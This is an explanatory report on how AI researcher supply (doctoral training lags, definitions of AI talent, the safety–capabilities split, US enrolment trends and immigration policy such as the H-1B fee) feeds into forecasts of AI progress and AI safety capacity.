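# Talent pipelines and forecasts of AI progress and AI safety capacity

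## How trained people enter a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date. Most forecasters make one by projecting growth in the inputs to AI development: computing power (compute), training data, better algorithms, and researchers. The talent pipeline is the route researchers take from university enrolment through a doctorate to a job, often in another country. It raises the questions of how far progress depends on researchers who are still in training and will do little independent work for years, and whether the number of people working on AI safety grows as fast as the number working to make AI more capable.

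### What a forecast predicts, and from what

Forecasters predict several different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes forecasts of the length of task an AI system can finish, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025, AI systems could finish software engineering tasks of about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate. That length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, and at the same pace it would reach several days by 2030.

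Other forecasts concern scores on a fixed test. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a plateau near 2025 abilities to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work.

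The *International AI Safety Report* names compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of AI progress. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. The report does not list researchers as a driver, although an earlier section mentions "specialised labour" as something every developer needs. This is defensible, because researchers affect a model mostly through the algorithms they invent and the data they prepare, so listing them separately would count the same contribution twice. But anyone who extends the algorithm trend to 2030 is also implicitly assuming that there will be enough researchers to sustain it.

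Economists who model AI progress tend to include researchers as an explicit input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes progress in two steps. First, human researchers, the AI systems that help them and compute for experiments together produce algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in what a model can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Better algorithms then combine with training compute to make the next model more capable. A change in the talent pipeline affects a forecast of this kind by changing its figure for research labour.

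Estimates differ on how much the number of researchers matters. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) estimates that 10% more researchers would yield about 8% more research output, and its conclusion describes labour as the most underappreciated input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives researchers a smaller role. Its main model leaves them out, and halving the growth of compute in that model halves the growth in task length. Adding researchers as a separate input only reduces the loss of growth in task length from 50% to about 45%, so continued hiring would make up for very little of a compute shortage.

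### Stock, flow and training lag

The stock is the number of researchers working at a given time. The flows are the people who join or leave in a year. One equation ties them together:

*researchers next year = researchers who stay + new graduates + net migration + people switching from other fields*

In symbols, R(t+1) = s·R(t) + G(t) + M(t) + F(t), where s is the share of researchers who stay. The number of new graduates, G(t), depends on how many people entered training years earlier. It equals c·E(t − d), where E is the number of people who enter training, c is the share of them who finish and go into research, and d is the time between starting training and doing independent research (the training lag).

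This is a standard way to model a workforce. The National Academies' *Applying the Model to the Biomedical and Behavioral Science Workforce*, a study of how many scientists the United States needed to train, has the same structure, with deaths, retirements and moves to other fields as separate outflows. The panel had no satisfactory data on immigration or emigration, so it left both out, and it thought its projections were probably too low as a result. The same omission would cause a larger error for AI research, where people cross borders easily.

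Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers. Each year 10% of them retire, die or take up other work, so 9,000 stay. Five years ago 1,000 people began a doctorate in AI, and 600 of them have now finished and found research jobs. Another 400 researchers arrive from abroad and 150 emigrate, a net gain of 250. In addition, 150 physicists and software engineers retrain as AI researchers. The total for next year is 9,000 + 600 + 250 + 150, or 10,000 again.

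Now suppose that the government persuades 50% more students to enrol, 1,500 a year instead of 1,000. The stock of researchers doesn't change for five years. Then 900 people graduate instead of 600, and the stock rises 3% to 10,300. Ten years after the change, it is about 11,200, or 12% larger than at the start. In the very long run it levels off at 13,000, or 30% larger, because by then 1,300 people leave and 1,300 arrive each year. The delay only partly explains why the stock grows so much less than enrolment. The other reason is that each year's graduates are few compared with the existing stock, even after the 50% increase.

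The other terms have no such delay. If 300 more researchers immigrated each year, the stock would grow by 3% in the first year. If the share who leave rose from 10% to 13%, the 300 extra departures would offset all the researchers the enrolment drive added in its first productive year. In a field of 500 people, 300 extra recruits would immediately enlarge the workforce by 60%, which matters for AI safety because its workforce is small.

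According to the National Academies' *Modeling the Biomedical/Behavioral Workforce*, stock-and-flow models do well over short periods because most of the people who will be doing research in a few years are already doing it. The models work well only while the rates of joining and leaving hold steady or change predictably.

If the number of entrants stays constant, shortening a training programme raises the number of graduates only temporarily. Ehrenberg (1991), in *A Stock Flow Model of Academic Labor Supply*, imagined a programme that 100 students enter every year and all complete in six years. If the programme is cut to five years, two classes graduate together, producing 200 doctorates in one year and then 100 a year as before. A forecaster who saw only the year of 200 might mistake it for the start of a boom.

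The data rarely cover every term in a forecast. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers computing departments in the United States and Canada, counts both new students (for 2025–26) and degrees awarded (for 2024–25). Topaz (2026) modelled the American mathematics pipeline but had data only on the yearly number of degrees, and so had to infer how many students were still enrolled.

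The equation works for any boundary, but the meaning of its terms depends on the boundary. Net migration is zero for the world as a whole, while nearly every new researcher at a single company comes from another employer or a university. A company can therefore double its research staff in a year while the world's supply of researchers hardly changes.

### Four meanings of "AI talent"

R needs a definition, and writers on AI talent use at least four.

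The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) measures talent largely by counting degree holders, the people with a qualification relevant to AI. This count includes graduates who go on to work in other fields and leaves out engineers who never finished university. It measures supply, and it can rank countries differently from other measures. China produces more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, but according to the same report, the United States produces a larger share of the top AI researchers.

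Authors and inventors are people with visible output, such as papers, datasets or models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, using data from the firm Zeki that do not cover China. A count of doctorates would miss most of this group, since 42% hold one. A count based on published work will tend to miss people whose employers keep their research private.

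Company staff are the people employed by firms that build AI, and estimates of their number depend mostly on the definition used. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) used a classifier to sort job advertisements by the duties they list, and estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train, scale or deploy AI systems. An earlier method from their own institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted everyone in certain occupations and gives nearly 28 million. The classifier found that only 52% of advertisements for data scientists involved building AI, compared with 94% of those for machine learning engineers. The 519,000 estimate assumes that the share of AI work in an occupation's advertisements equals the share among people already employed in it, which nobody has tested directly for AI jobs.

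Worldwide counts have the same problem. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, counts about 1.6 million AI professionals outside China, but that total includes people who merely know something about AI. Germany accounts for about 117,000 of them, of whom just over 17,000 are researchers and engineers working with deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Job titles do not reliably show who does AI work. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) gives the example of a software engineer who spends 80% of her time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does conventional programming.

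Researchers at frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models) are the smallest group, the closest to what a forecasting model needs, and the hardest to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, collects reports of the labs' full-time staff but warns that the totals are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's includes support roles whose counterparts at Google may sit outside Google DeepMind. Many of the staff are also not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

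Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire next, and its existing staff may have a different mix of roles. But if sales teams are growing faster than research teams, total headcount overstates the growth of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that frontier lab staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Because such totals can mislead, they ask the labs to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers.

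Even within one industry, a broad definition of talent can give a far larger count than a strict one. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for people able to do machine learning research at 403 consultancies that sell machine learning services and employed 3.27 million people. Their central estimate was about 1,100 qualified researchers, or one employee in every 2,900, with an 80% interval from roughly 250 to 3,200. The method can undercount badly. Applied to Anthropic, which then had 2,000 employees, it found nine researchers, a figure Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. But after any plausible correction, researchers would still be a small fraction of the consultancies' employees.

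### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research is work meant to keep them from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Many people do safety research part-time, so careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. For example, ten people who work on safety full-time and twenty who spend one day in five on it are 30 people but 14 FTE.

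Writers disagree about what "safety" covers. The term once referred mainly to the alignment and control of possible future systems with general human-level intelligence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces how it grew to include misuse by criminals, and argues that it should cover only unintended harm, with deliberate attacks left to security. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a wide definition, with sections on cyberattacks and the labour market. Someone who protects a model from hackers counts as a safety researcher only under the wide definition.

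The harder problem is that the same work can advance both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment in the plainest sense, because the model then does more of what people ask, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) has a checklist for researchers that counts "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness among general capabilities. Interpretability has the same double use, because a team that discovers why a model makes a certain kind of mistake may have found a way to detect deception or to build a better model.

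One response is to judge research by its effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work, and proposes that safety researchers show an improvement in safety beyond what would have happened by default. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns against relying on the label, since people tend to treat whatever a safety team releases as safety research, and recommends that every new safety test come with a measure of how closely its scores track general capability. These tests are sensible for a paper but hard to apply to a person, whose work over a year may include both safety and capabilities research, so counts of safety researchers usually rely on team names or on what people say they do.

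How a forecast classifies researchers can change its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers several times over. For example, a lab might have 500 people making models more capable, 50 working on interpretability and evaluation, and 100 training models to follow instructions. The lab has one safety researcher for every 12 capabilities researchers if those 100 count as capabilities researchers, and three for every ten if they count as safety researchers.

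Whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research depends on how fast each grows, so the boundary between the two fields matters less here, as long as it stays in the same place each year. If a safety field of 1,000 people and a capabilities field of 10,000 both grow by 25% in a year, the ratio between them stays the same, but the difference widens from 9,000 people to 11,250.

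## From enrolment to doctorate: a delay of about five years

For doctorates, the best official source on the training lag in the stock-and-flow equation is the *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, a yearly census of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the US National Science Foundation, runs the survey. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* reports that computer scientists who finished in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme. The 2022 median was 5.8 years, so the figure is stable, and the "about five years" in this section's heading is a little short.

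The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The same graduates had finished their bachelor's degrees 8.0 years before the doctorate and entered graduate school 6.8 years before it, since some took a master's degree first. Their median age at the doctorate was 30.

These medians cover only people who finished, because the census does not count students who drop out. In a growing field they are also slightly too low. Recent classes are larger than older ones, so quick finishers from recent classes outnumber slow finishers from older ones.

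### The steps of a doctorate

American universities take most doctoral applications in the winter before entry and make their offers in the spring. New students take courses, join a research group and usually sit a qualifying exam within two or three years. They then research a thesis, defend it before a committee and receive the degree. The table shows the number of people at each step in 2025 in the computing departments that answered the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey.

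| Step | Total in 2025 | Departments reporting | Average per department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 47,267 | 125 | 378 |
| Offers of a place | 5,955 | 141 | 42 |
| New students | 3,140 | 141 | 22 |
| Passed the qualifying exam | 2,400 | 93 | 26 |
| Defended a thesis | 1,583 | 94 | 17 |
| Received a doctorate | 2,198 | 109 | 20 |

The rows count different people. Most of those who defended a thesis in 2025 applied in about 2019, so dividing one row by another doesn't give a drop-out rate. The departments that answered also varied from question to question, which explains how more people could receive doctorates than defend theses.

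The average department made one offer for every nine applications, but people usually apply to several universities, so an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer is much higher. Multiple applications also make it hard to tell how much the number of applicants has grown. In the 63 departments that the Association follows from year to year, international applications rose 88%, from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, while domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. If the average foreign applicant sent six applications in 2022 and ten in 2025, the number of foreign applicants grew by only about 13%.

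American departments had lost track of more than a quarter of their 2025 graduates. Among those whose first job they knew, 62% went into industry and 32% into academia, and among those whose location they knew, 93% stayed in the United States. Some graduates take a temporary research post, or postdoc, which adds a year or more before they run their own projects. In computer and information sciences, the share of graduates with definite plans who were heading for a postdoc rose by six to eight percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

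### Record doctorates and smaller classes

In 2025 the 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in computer science, up 16.1% in a year and 50.6% since 2020. In the same survey, the number of new doctoral students fell 15.0% in a year to 1,446, which is 15.6% below the 2021 peak of 1,714.

Both are true because the two groups started about six years apart. The 1,351 students who graduated in the academic year 2024–25 started, at the median pace, in about 2019. The 1,446 new students started in autumn 2025 and will mostly finish around 2031, so the Computing Research Association expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s.

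The Association also suggests that 2025 may be at or near the high point for doctorates, but this is less certain. The peak class, which entered in 2021, should finish around 2027, and the 2024 class, almost as large at about 1,700 students, should finish around 2030. Departments expect to award an average of 23 doctorates each next year, compared with 20 in 2025, though fewer of them answered that question. The small class that entered in 2020, about 1,230 students, supports the Association's suggestion.

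If classes stay at 1,446, though, a fall in doctorates is very hard to avoid, because departments could keep awarding 1,351 a year only if 93% of entering students finished.

The 63 departments reported both enrolment and degrees every year from 2020 to 2025, so changes in who answers the survey can't produce a false trend. But they are only 28% of the 226 departments that the Computing Research Association invited, and most belong to large research universities. They awarded 1,164 computer science doctorates in 2024, about two thirds of the 1,772 that NCSES counted nationally. A wider comparison by the Association, which includes computer engineering and information science, gives similar results for doctoral programmes. The number of new doctoral students fell 12.8% across 119 departments, and the number of doctoral degrees rose 14.4% across 98.

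The choice of departments matters much more for bachelor's enrolment. New bachelor's students in computer science fell 12.9% in the departments that reported every year, while new bachelor's majors in the wider comparison rose 1.2%. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of bachelor's degrees awarded still rose 12.8% to a record 32,266 because the large classes of the early 2020s were graduating.

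Enrolment fell fastest at master's level. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new master's students in computer science fell 10.3%, and total master's enrolment fell 26% in a single year, from 35,735 to 26,367. The total fell faster than the intake partly because the very large classes of 2021 and 2022 had finished. Degrees awarded fell only 2.8%, to 16,001, but a master's degree takes one or two years, so the smaller intake will show in graduate numbers by about 2027.

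### Why doctoral entry fell

Applications rose while entry fell, so a loss of interest among students is an unlikely cause. The decline also extends well beyond computing. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (NCSES, 2026) reports that the number of first-time, full-time doctoral students across science, engineering and health fell 9.9% in 2025, while total doctoral enrolment rose 0.9%. The number of new students on temporary visas fell 16.2%, and the number of citizens and permanent residents fell 4.4%, according to *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese news article on the NCSES figures. Visa policy may explain some of the difference. Zhou also points to funding, because many doctoral students are funded by a professor's research grant, and a university that can't count on its grants for the next five or six years hesitates to offer a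 place.

The number of professors sets another limit, because each can supervise only so many students. In 2025, 90% of the 109 departments that reported on departures lost at least one faculty member, and the median loss was two, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Of those who left, 39% retired, 38% moved to another academic post and only 7.5% went to industry. A move between universities takes a supervisor from the first department but doesn't reduce the national supply.

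The 89 departments that the Association tracks for staffing also had about 160 fewer professors than a year earlier, a drop of 5%. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each professor, and at that rate the loss would eventually mean about 70 fewer doctorates a year. Departments expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but in 2025 they filled only 303 of the 388 assistant professor posts they tried to fill.

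The first figures for autumn 2026 suggest that the decline has continued. Graduate enrolment in computer and information science fell 10.4%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), after a 14.0% fall that the Clearinghouse reported for autumn 2025. The combined fall is about 23%. Most graduate students in computing are studying for a master's, so these figures are weak evidence about doctorates. The Research Center reports that doctoral enrolment across all fields fell 0.5%, but total enrolment can fall slightly even when the number of new students drops sharply. New students make up less than a fifth of all doctoral students, so a class 15% smaller than the last reduces total enrolment by less than 3%.

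Admissions figures show changes sooner. Zhou reports that 55 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026, the second clear fall in a row. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) quotes survey figures showing international doctoral applications down 21% and domestic ones up 3%. These figures cover all subjects, but they suggest that the surge in foreign applications to computing may not last. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports Institute of International Education data showing that American universities had 15% fewer international graduate students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. If computing departments admitted another small class in 2026, the shortage of new doctorates will last into 2032.

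### Shortages and cobwebs

Economists have studied how training lags affect labour markets since the 1950s, when American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how such a shortage can last for years while salaries rise. When demand keeps growing, the salary needed to fill every post keeps rising, and employers take too long to raise pay to catch up.

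Suppose that growth adds 100 research jobs a year at any given salary. Each extra $10,000 of salary removes 50 vacancies, because more people take up the work and employers drop some of the jobs. Pay must then rise by $20,000 a year to offset the growth. If employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every ten vacancies, they will raise it by $20,000 a year only when there are 200 vacancies. The number of vacancies therefore settles at 200 for as long as demand grows at the same pace.

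In general, the lasting shortage equals the yearly growth in demand divided by the product of the yearly pay rise per vacancy and the number of vacancies that each extra dollar of pay removes. A long training lag reduces the number removed, because higher pay can't produce a new doctorate within the year. If a $10,000 pay rise removed only 25 vacancies instead of 50, the shortage would double to 400 vacancies.

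University hiring in 2025 fits this account fairly well. When departments gave a main reason for an unfilled post, 46% said that candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21% said that they hadn't found a suitable person. Candidates existed but preferred other jobs on the terms offered. New computer science doctorates as a whole don't look scarce, however. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports that employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers planned to pay them an average of $121,667 in 2026, 4.2% less than the year before, after an earlier fall of 9.2%. In a shortage of Arrow and Capron's kind, pay would be rising, so any shortage of AI researchers must concern a narrower group.

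Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) examines what happens if students choose a subject based on current salaries. A high salary attracts a large class, which graduates years later and drives the salary down. The low salary then attracts a small class, and the cycle repeats. The model is named for the web-like path that salary and class size trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

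For example, suppose a field awards 1,000 doctorates a year at a starting salary of $150,000. Each additional 100 graduates lower the salary by $10,000, and each additional $10,000 in salary attracts 80 more new students. Everyone who enrols finishes in five years. Demand then jumps, and employers will pay $200,000 when there are 1,000 graduates.

| Year | New doctorates | Starting salary | New students |
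|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $200,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 1,400 | $160,000 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 1,080 | $192,000 | 1,336 |
| 15 | 1,336 | $166,400 | 1,131 |
| Eventually | 1,222 | $177,800 | 1,222 |

Students who enrol in year 0 expect $200,000 but receive $160,000 when they graduate in year 5. The low salary discourages students from enrolling that year, so there are too few graduates in year 10. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, and the field takes decades to settle. If each $10,000 attracted 100 more students instead of 80, the swings would stay the same size, and with a stronger response they would grow. A forecast that extended the enrolment trend from the first five years would greatly overestimate the number of researchers.

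Critics of the cobweb model doubt that students are so short-sighted. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen (2004) found that enrolment in American engineering programmes followed the earnings students could expect over a career, and that students took likely changes in demand into account. In the example, such students would realise that 1,400 graduates couldn't all earn $200,000, so about 1,222 would enrol from the start. The salary would drop to $177,800 in year 5 and stay there. The boom and bust would disappear, but the first larger class would still take five years to arrive.

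Both accounts can explain why computing now attracts fewer undergraduates in some places. *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* (Opperman, 2025) reports that the number of Princeton students declaring the engineering version of the computer science major fell from 150 in the class of 2026 to 117 in the class of 2027 and 74 in the class of 2028. Tom Griffiths, who directs the university's AI laboratory, told Opperman that he understood why students try to predict the job market they will graduate into. This sounds like Ryoo and Rosen's forward-looking student. But a student who simply expects the layoffs in this year's headlines to continue will behave just as Freeman's students did. Szymon Rusinkiewicz, the head of the computer science department, thinks the fear that AI will take programmers' jobs doesn't quite match reality. If he is right, the small classes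 of the late 2020s may find plenty of work.

Neither model fits the 2025 fall in doctoral entry very well. In both, students' choices determine class size, but doctoral programmes in computing had nine applications for each offer, and applications rose as projected pay fell. Universities seem to have limited entry to the number of students they could fund and supervise. Research budgets and the number of professors are therefore better leading indicators for doctorates than salaries. Salaries matter more for bachelor's and master's courses, which can usually expand with demand.

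### The doctorate as a measure of AI researchers

So far this report has used the doctorate as a proxy for training as an AI researcher, but most of the people in Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors in the United States do not hold one. Of the 220,520 people counted, 42%, or about 92,600, hold a doctorate. The other 128,000 or so have published AI work or patented an invention without one.

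Even the 92,600 can't all have come through American computing departments. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. At that rate, producing 92,600 would take 36 years, and the yearly number used to be much lower. Many of the 92,600 must have trained abroad, or in subjects such as physics, engineering and mathematics. Many computing doctorates also go to people who specialise in something other than AI. The yearly number of American computing doctorates is therefore a poor measure of the number of new AI researchers, though it still shows whether one important source is growing or shrinking.

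The other routes are shorter. A master's degree takes one or two years, and the departments in the Taulbee cohort awarded almost 12 master's degrees in computer science for every doctorate. If one master's graduate in 12 went into AI research, that route would supply about as many researchers as all the doctorates. A physicist or experienced software engineer who switches to AI may need a year or less. Doctoral students also publish papers long before they graduate, so they make part of their contribution early.

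If 42 of every 100 new AI researchers held doctorates that took 5.7 years, 30 came from two-year master's courses and 28 retrained for a year, the average lag would be 3.3 years rather than 5.7. If demand then rose and all three routes expanded in proportion, 28% of the extra researchers would arrive after one year, another 30% after two and the remaining 42% after nearly six. The mix is invented apart from the 42%, which describes people already in the field and may not hold for newcomers.

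How much this shortens the wait depends on whether the three groups can do the same work. If AI projects need a few people with long research training to choose the problems and many others to build and run the experiments, extra engineers will help only until there are too few people to direct them. After that, the time it takes to complete a doctorate will again limit how fast capacity grows. The HAI figure can't be used to tell whether the groups are interchangeable, because it doesn't distinguish who led the work from who contributed to it.

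The quick routes also depend on earlier training. A physicist who joins an AI company after a few months of study has usually already spent five or six years on a physics doctorate, often in another country.

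## Migration: a faster flow, and one that mostly moves talent

A country that hires a trained researcher from abroad skips the training lag, because the researcher has already earned a doctorate in another country, which paid for much of it. The remaining delay is mostly paperwork. Under the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, employers typically enter a lottery in March and selected workers can start in October. Researchers can leave even faster, since going home rarely requires a visa.

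The United States depends heavily on this flow. According to Interface, foreign workers make up 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions. Migration also supplies the slow route, doctoral training. Nonresidents were 64% of the new computer science doctoral students in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, and 70% of those whose residency the departments knew. Refusing a work visa today means one fewer researcher in the country this year, but the loss from refusing a student visa doesn't appear until about 2032.

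### The 89% fall

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web summary of the corresponding AI Index chapter, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States was 89% lower than in 2017, and "down 80% in the last year alone". The 80% is the drop from the 2024 flow to the 2025 flow, not a share of the total fall since 2017. If the flow in 2017 was 100, it was 55 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the total fall came in the last year.

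The chart beside the headline shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, although the headline refers to people moving to the United States, as does Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own digest of the findings. Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. If 500 researchers arrive each month and 264 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals then drop to 226 and departures to 200, the net gain is 26, a fall of 89%, while arrivals have fallen by only 55%. The full report by Stanford HAI finds that arrivals and departures are both declining, so arrivals have probably fallen by less than the headline suggests.

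The chart gives no unit beyond "12-month rolling avg.", but the values are almost certainly people per month. Every value Stanford HAI prints is a whole number divided by 12, as an average of twelve monthly headcounts would be. The American figure of 26.00 is 312/12, India's −16.92 is −203/12 and France's 0.08 is 1/12. Multiplying by 12 gives the yearly totals in the table. The 2017 and 2024 rows are calculated from the 89% and 80% figures, assuming both describe net flow.

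| Year | Net arrivals per month | Net arrivals per year | Share of the 2025 US pool of 220,520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (implied) | 236 | about 2,800 | 1.3% |
| 2022 (peak) | 324.6 | 3,895 | 1.8% |
| 2024 (implied) | 130 | about 1,560 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | 0.14% |

The 80% fall therefore amounts to about 1,250 people, or 0.6% of the American pool. The fall since 2022 is larger, at nearly 3,600 people a year. That is more than the 2,595 doctorates that American universities awarded in computing in 2024, although fewer than half of the people in this pool hold a doctorate. If net arrivals stayed at the 2025 level for five years instead of returning to the 2022 level, the United States would gain about 17,900 fewer researchers, equal to 8% of its present pool. This would matter, but the pool would change much more slowly than a reader might expect from an 80% fall.

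### How far to trust the figure

All of these numbers come from Zeki, a British firm that sells data on technical talent. It tracks 658,000 people with visible AI output in 21 countries. China, the main rival of the United States, is not one of them, so the dataset is a poor guide to moves between the two. Many of the counts are also tiny. France's 0.08 means a net gain of one person in a year, and the dataset covers 18,820 people there.

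Zeki's method may also exaggerate the recent fall. Zeki takes people's locations from their career histories and assumes that they still live at their last known location. Many people update their online profiles months after they move, so data for the latest year will tend to miss moves in both directions, which shrinks the calculated net flow towards zero.

There is some evidence that estimates of American net flow have been revised upward before. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes an April 2025 Zeki report in which American arrivals and departures had reached balance. A year later the AI Index, also using Zeki's data, showed a positive American net flow in every year since 2020. The two datasets differ, as the earlier one covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, but late profile updates would produce the same kind of revision. The 2025 figure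 of 26.0 may rise too.

Zeki Data also has a commercial interest in dramatic findings. *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), its press release for the April report, predicted that the United States would stop being the destination of choice for top AI talent in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the United States is still the main destination, but its lead is narrowing rapidly.

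Other data suggest a smaller change in the same direction. The consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) records a 19% fall in international moves by people with doctorates, the steepest for any group it tracks. That figure covers all subjects and many destinations, so some of the American decline reflects a general slowdown. Interface, using data from another firm, Revelio Labs, finds that more AI professionals now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. In the same data, the share of American workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This is presumably a share of people who changed jobs, since 6% of all workers can't have emigrated in a year.

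The timing suggests that visa policy did not start the decline. In the chart Tech.co describes, the American net flow began to fall in late 2022. Zeki blamed cuts to federal science funding, weaker hiring by large companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. The funding cuts it meant came in early 2025, too late to explain the first two years, so weaker hiring is a better candidate.

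### Who stays after a doctorate

The United States can also gain researchers by keeping the foreign students it trains. The Taulbee figure of 93% for new doctorates who stay in the country leaves out graduates whom departments had lost track of. If all of them had gone abroad, the share staying would be below 70%. The true share is probably closer to 93% than to 70%, but somewhat below 93% because graduates who leave the country are harder to trace.

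The 93% also combines American and foreign graduates. Foreign students earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics, according to Interface. If half of the Taulbee graduates were foreign, and only foreign graduates left, then 86% of the foreign graduates stayed.

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) reports that about 77% of foreign students who earned American STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017. Among Chinese graduates, the share was about 90%. These graduates built their careers under friendlier immigration rules, so the figures show what is possible more than what today's students will do.

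A first job is also weak evidence that a foreign graduate will stay, because new graduates don't need a work visa to take one. Optional Practical Training lets science and engineering graduates work for up to 36 months on their student status. Someone who graduated in 2025 may not need an H-1B until 2028, so recent changes in visa policy will take up to three years to show up in stay rates. The administration has also proposed limiting foreign students to fixed periods of stay, which according to Interface would close this route from a degree to a job.

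### The visa fee and the student visa

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers (*Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Federal Register, 2025). Employers otherwise pay roughly $2,000 to $5,000. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, national-interest exceptions were to be "extraordinarily rare".

Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that the fee did not generally apply to standard renewals or to people already in the country on student visas. It therefore fell mainly on people whom employers recruited directly from abroad, and gave companies a reason to prefer foreigners with American degrees.

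The fee equals about ten months' pay for a new computer science PhD graduate on the average planned salary of about $122,000. That could easily stop a university from hiring a junior researcher, but a frontier lab competing for an experienced one would probably pay it.

The fee's effect on numbers also depends on the annual limit. The United States issues 65,000 H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). As long as applicants outnumber visas, a fee changes who gets a visa but not how many are issued. Universities' own hires are exempt from the limit, so a fee would reduce the number of foreign workers they recruit.

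The fee lasted about nine months. In June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for the 20 states that had challenged it, finding that it was an unlawful tax (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to revive it. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a similar charge of $103,265 through ordinary regulation (Accounting Today, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026). This charge would apply only to new visas that count towards the annual limit, so it would not apply to universities. In September the president extended the original order by a year even though the courts had blocked it. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, groups the extension with other new limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

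An employer planning to recruit abroad in 2027 therefore can't know whether the fee will be zero or above $100,000. Some companies have responded by moving jobs abroad instead of bringing workers to the United States. According to Pavithran, Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the large H-1B users that have expanded in India. A researcher hired in Bengaluru instead of California isn't counted in the American talent stock but still counts toward the company's staff and the world total.

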